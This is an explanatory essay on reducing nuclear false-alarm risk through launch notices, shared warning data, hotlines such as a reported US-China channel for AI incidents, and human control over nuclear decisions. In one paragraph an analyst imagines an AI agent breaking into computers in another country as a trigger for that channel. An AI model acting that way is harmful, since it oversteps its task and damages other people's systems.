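Some false alarms begin with a real rocket launch, which advance notice can explain. Since 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The Russian–American agreement is separate from New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026.

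The better a launch notification system works, the more suspicious a missing notice becomes. If a country hears in advance about 95 of every 100 harmless launches, and an attacker would give no notice, a missing notice multiplies the odds of attack by 20. That helps a crew identify a real attack, but it also means a notice lost in a government office can make a harmless launch look like one. In 1995, Norway's launch notice failed to reach the Russian radar crew. Officials therefore have to deliver notices to the crew on duty, in a form that software can match with a detection. An attacker could announce a false test, but its missiles would have to follow the announced path to keep up the pretence.

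Shared warning data would help a country whose own sensors have gaps. Over New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado and watched American missile-warning data, in case the year 2000 computer bug caused false alarms. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

Sharing warning data would be more valuable for a launch by a third country or a fault in one side's sensors, when both partners want the truth, than for an attack by one partner on the other. A country would be foolish to trust data from a state it suspects of attacking, although that state would have to fake the data convincingly while officers from the other side watched. Each partner would also learn something about how well the other's satellites work, which partly explains why militaries are reluctant to share.

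A hotline lets one government ask what the other is doing. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would disclose.

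The United States and China were still setting up the channel on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Bessent as saying that the channel was meant to let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

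Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were thinking mostly of civilian accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for a call. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Her scenario is the closest to a false warning, but nothing published so far commits either government to alerting the leaders quickly.

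In early warning, a call would be most useful for admitting that software had produced a false alarm and that some forces had moved because of it. Brezhnev's message about the American false alarm of November 1979 came five days after the event, and Carter's officials disputed it in their reply. A call within minutes might have served both sides better. Officers would hesitate to reveal a fault in their warning system to the country it monitors, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand on a short message that revealed little. It could state that a warning was false, that certain movements were precautions, and when they would end.

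Channels also fail for political reasons. China suspended talks on military safety at sea in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing should be in the habit of talking before they have to use the line. There are small signs of that habit. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a meeting of the two militaries' crisis communication group on 2 and 3 November and maritime talks later that month.

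Putin joined the American and Chinese leaders at Shenzhen on 19 November. The three reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. An agreement by all three to notify each other of launches would be a modest first subject for the dialogue, since it would not require weapons cuts, which China has refused to discuss.

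### Is there time, and can anyone check?

Critics of these safeguards can argue that human checks take time a president does not have. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that the present arrangement is already poor. A president with only a few minutes cannot carefully weigh military effects and civilian deaths, so a decision-support tool might allow better judgement. That is plausible for a calculation such as the likely deaths from a given strike, which experts could examine in peacetime. It is much less plausible for judging whether the attack is real, and a president who received better options sooner might spend less time on that question.

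Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. In a battle between ships or aircraft, the side that waits for a person may lose. A nuclear decision is different because a country with forces that can survive an attack gains little by answering in ten minutes instead of ten hours. Armed forces could automate interceptors that have to hit an incoming missile within seconds and still keep the automated system from issuing nuclear warnings.

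The harder objection is that a promise to keep a human in the loop is difficult to verify. Inspectors cannot see how far an officer relies on a screen, and engineers could change the software the day after a visit, so a state that broke its promise might never be caught. Many of the other measures do not depend on such a promise. Separate sensors, labelled reports and better drills protect the country that adopts them, whatever its rivals do. The other side can partly check launch notices, because its satellites will detect an unannounced launch.

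Secrecy would also defeat the purpose of the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz studied, since the target has to know about the machine to fear it. A system meant only to guarantee retaliation can still work if it is secret. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and most of the outside world learned of it only after the Cold War ended.
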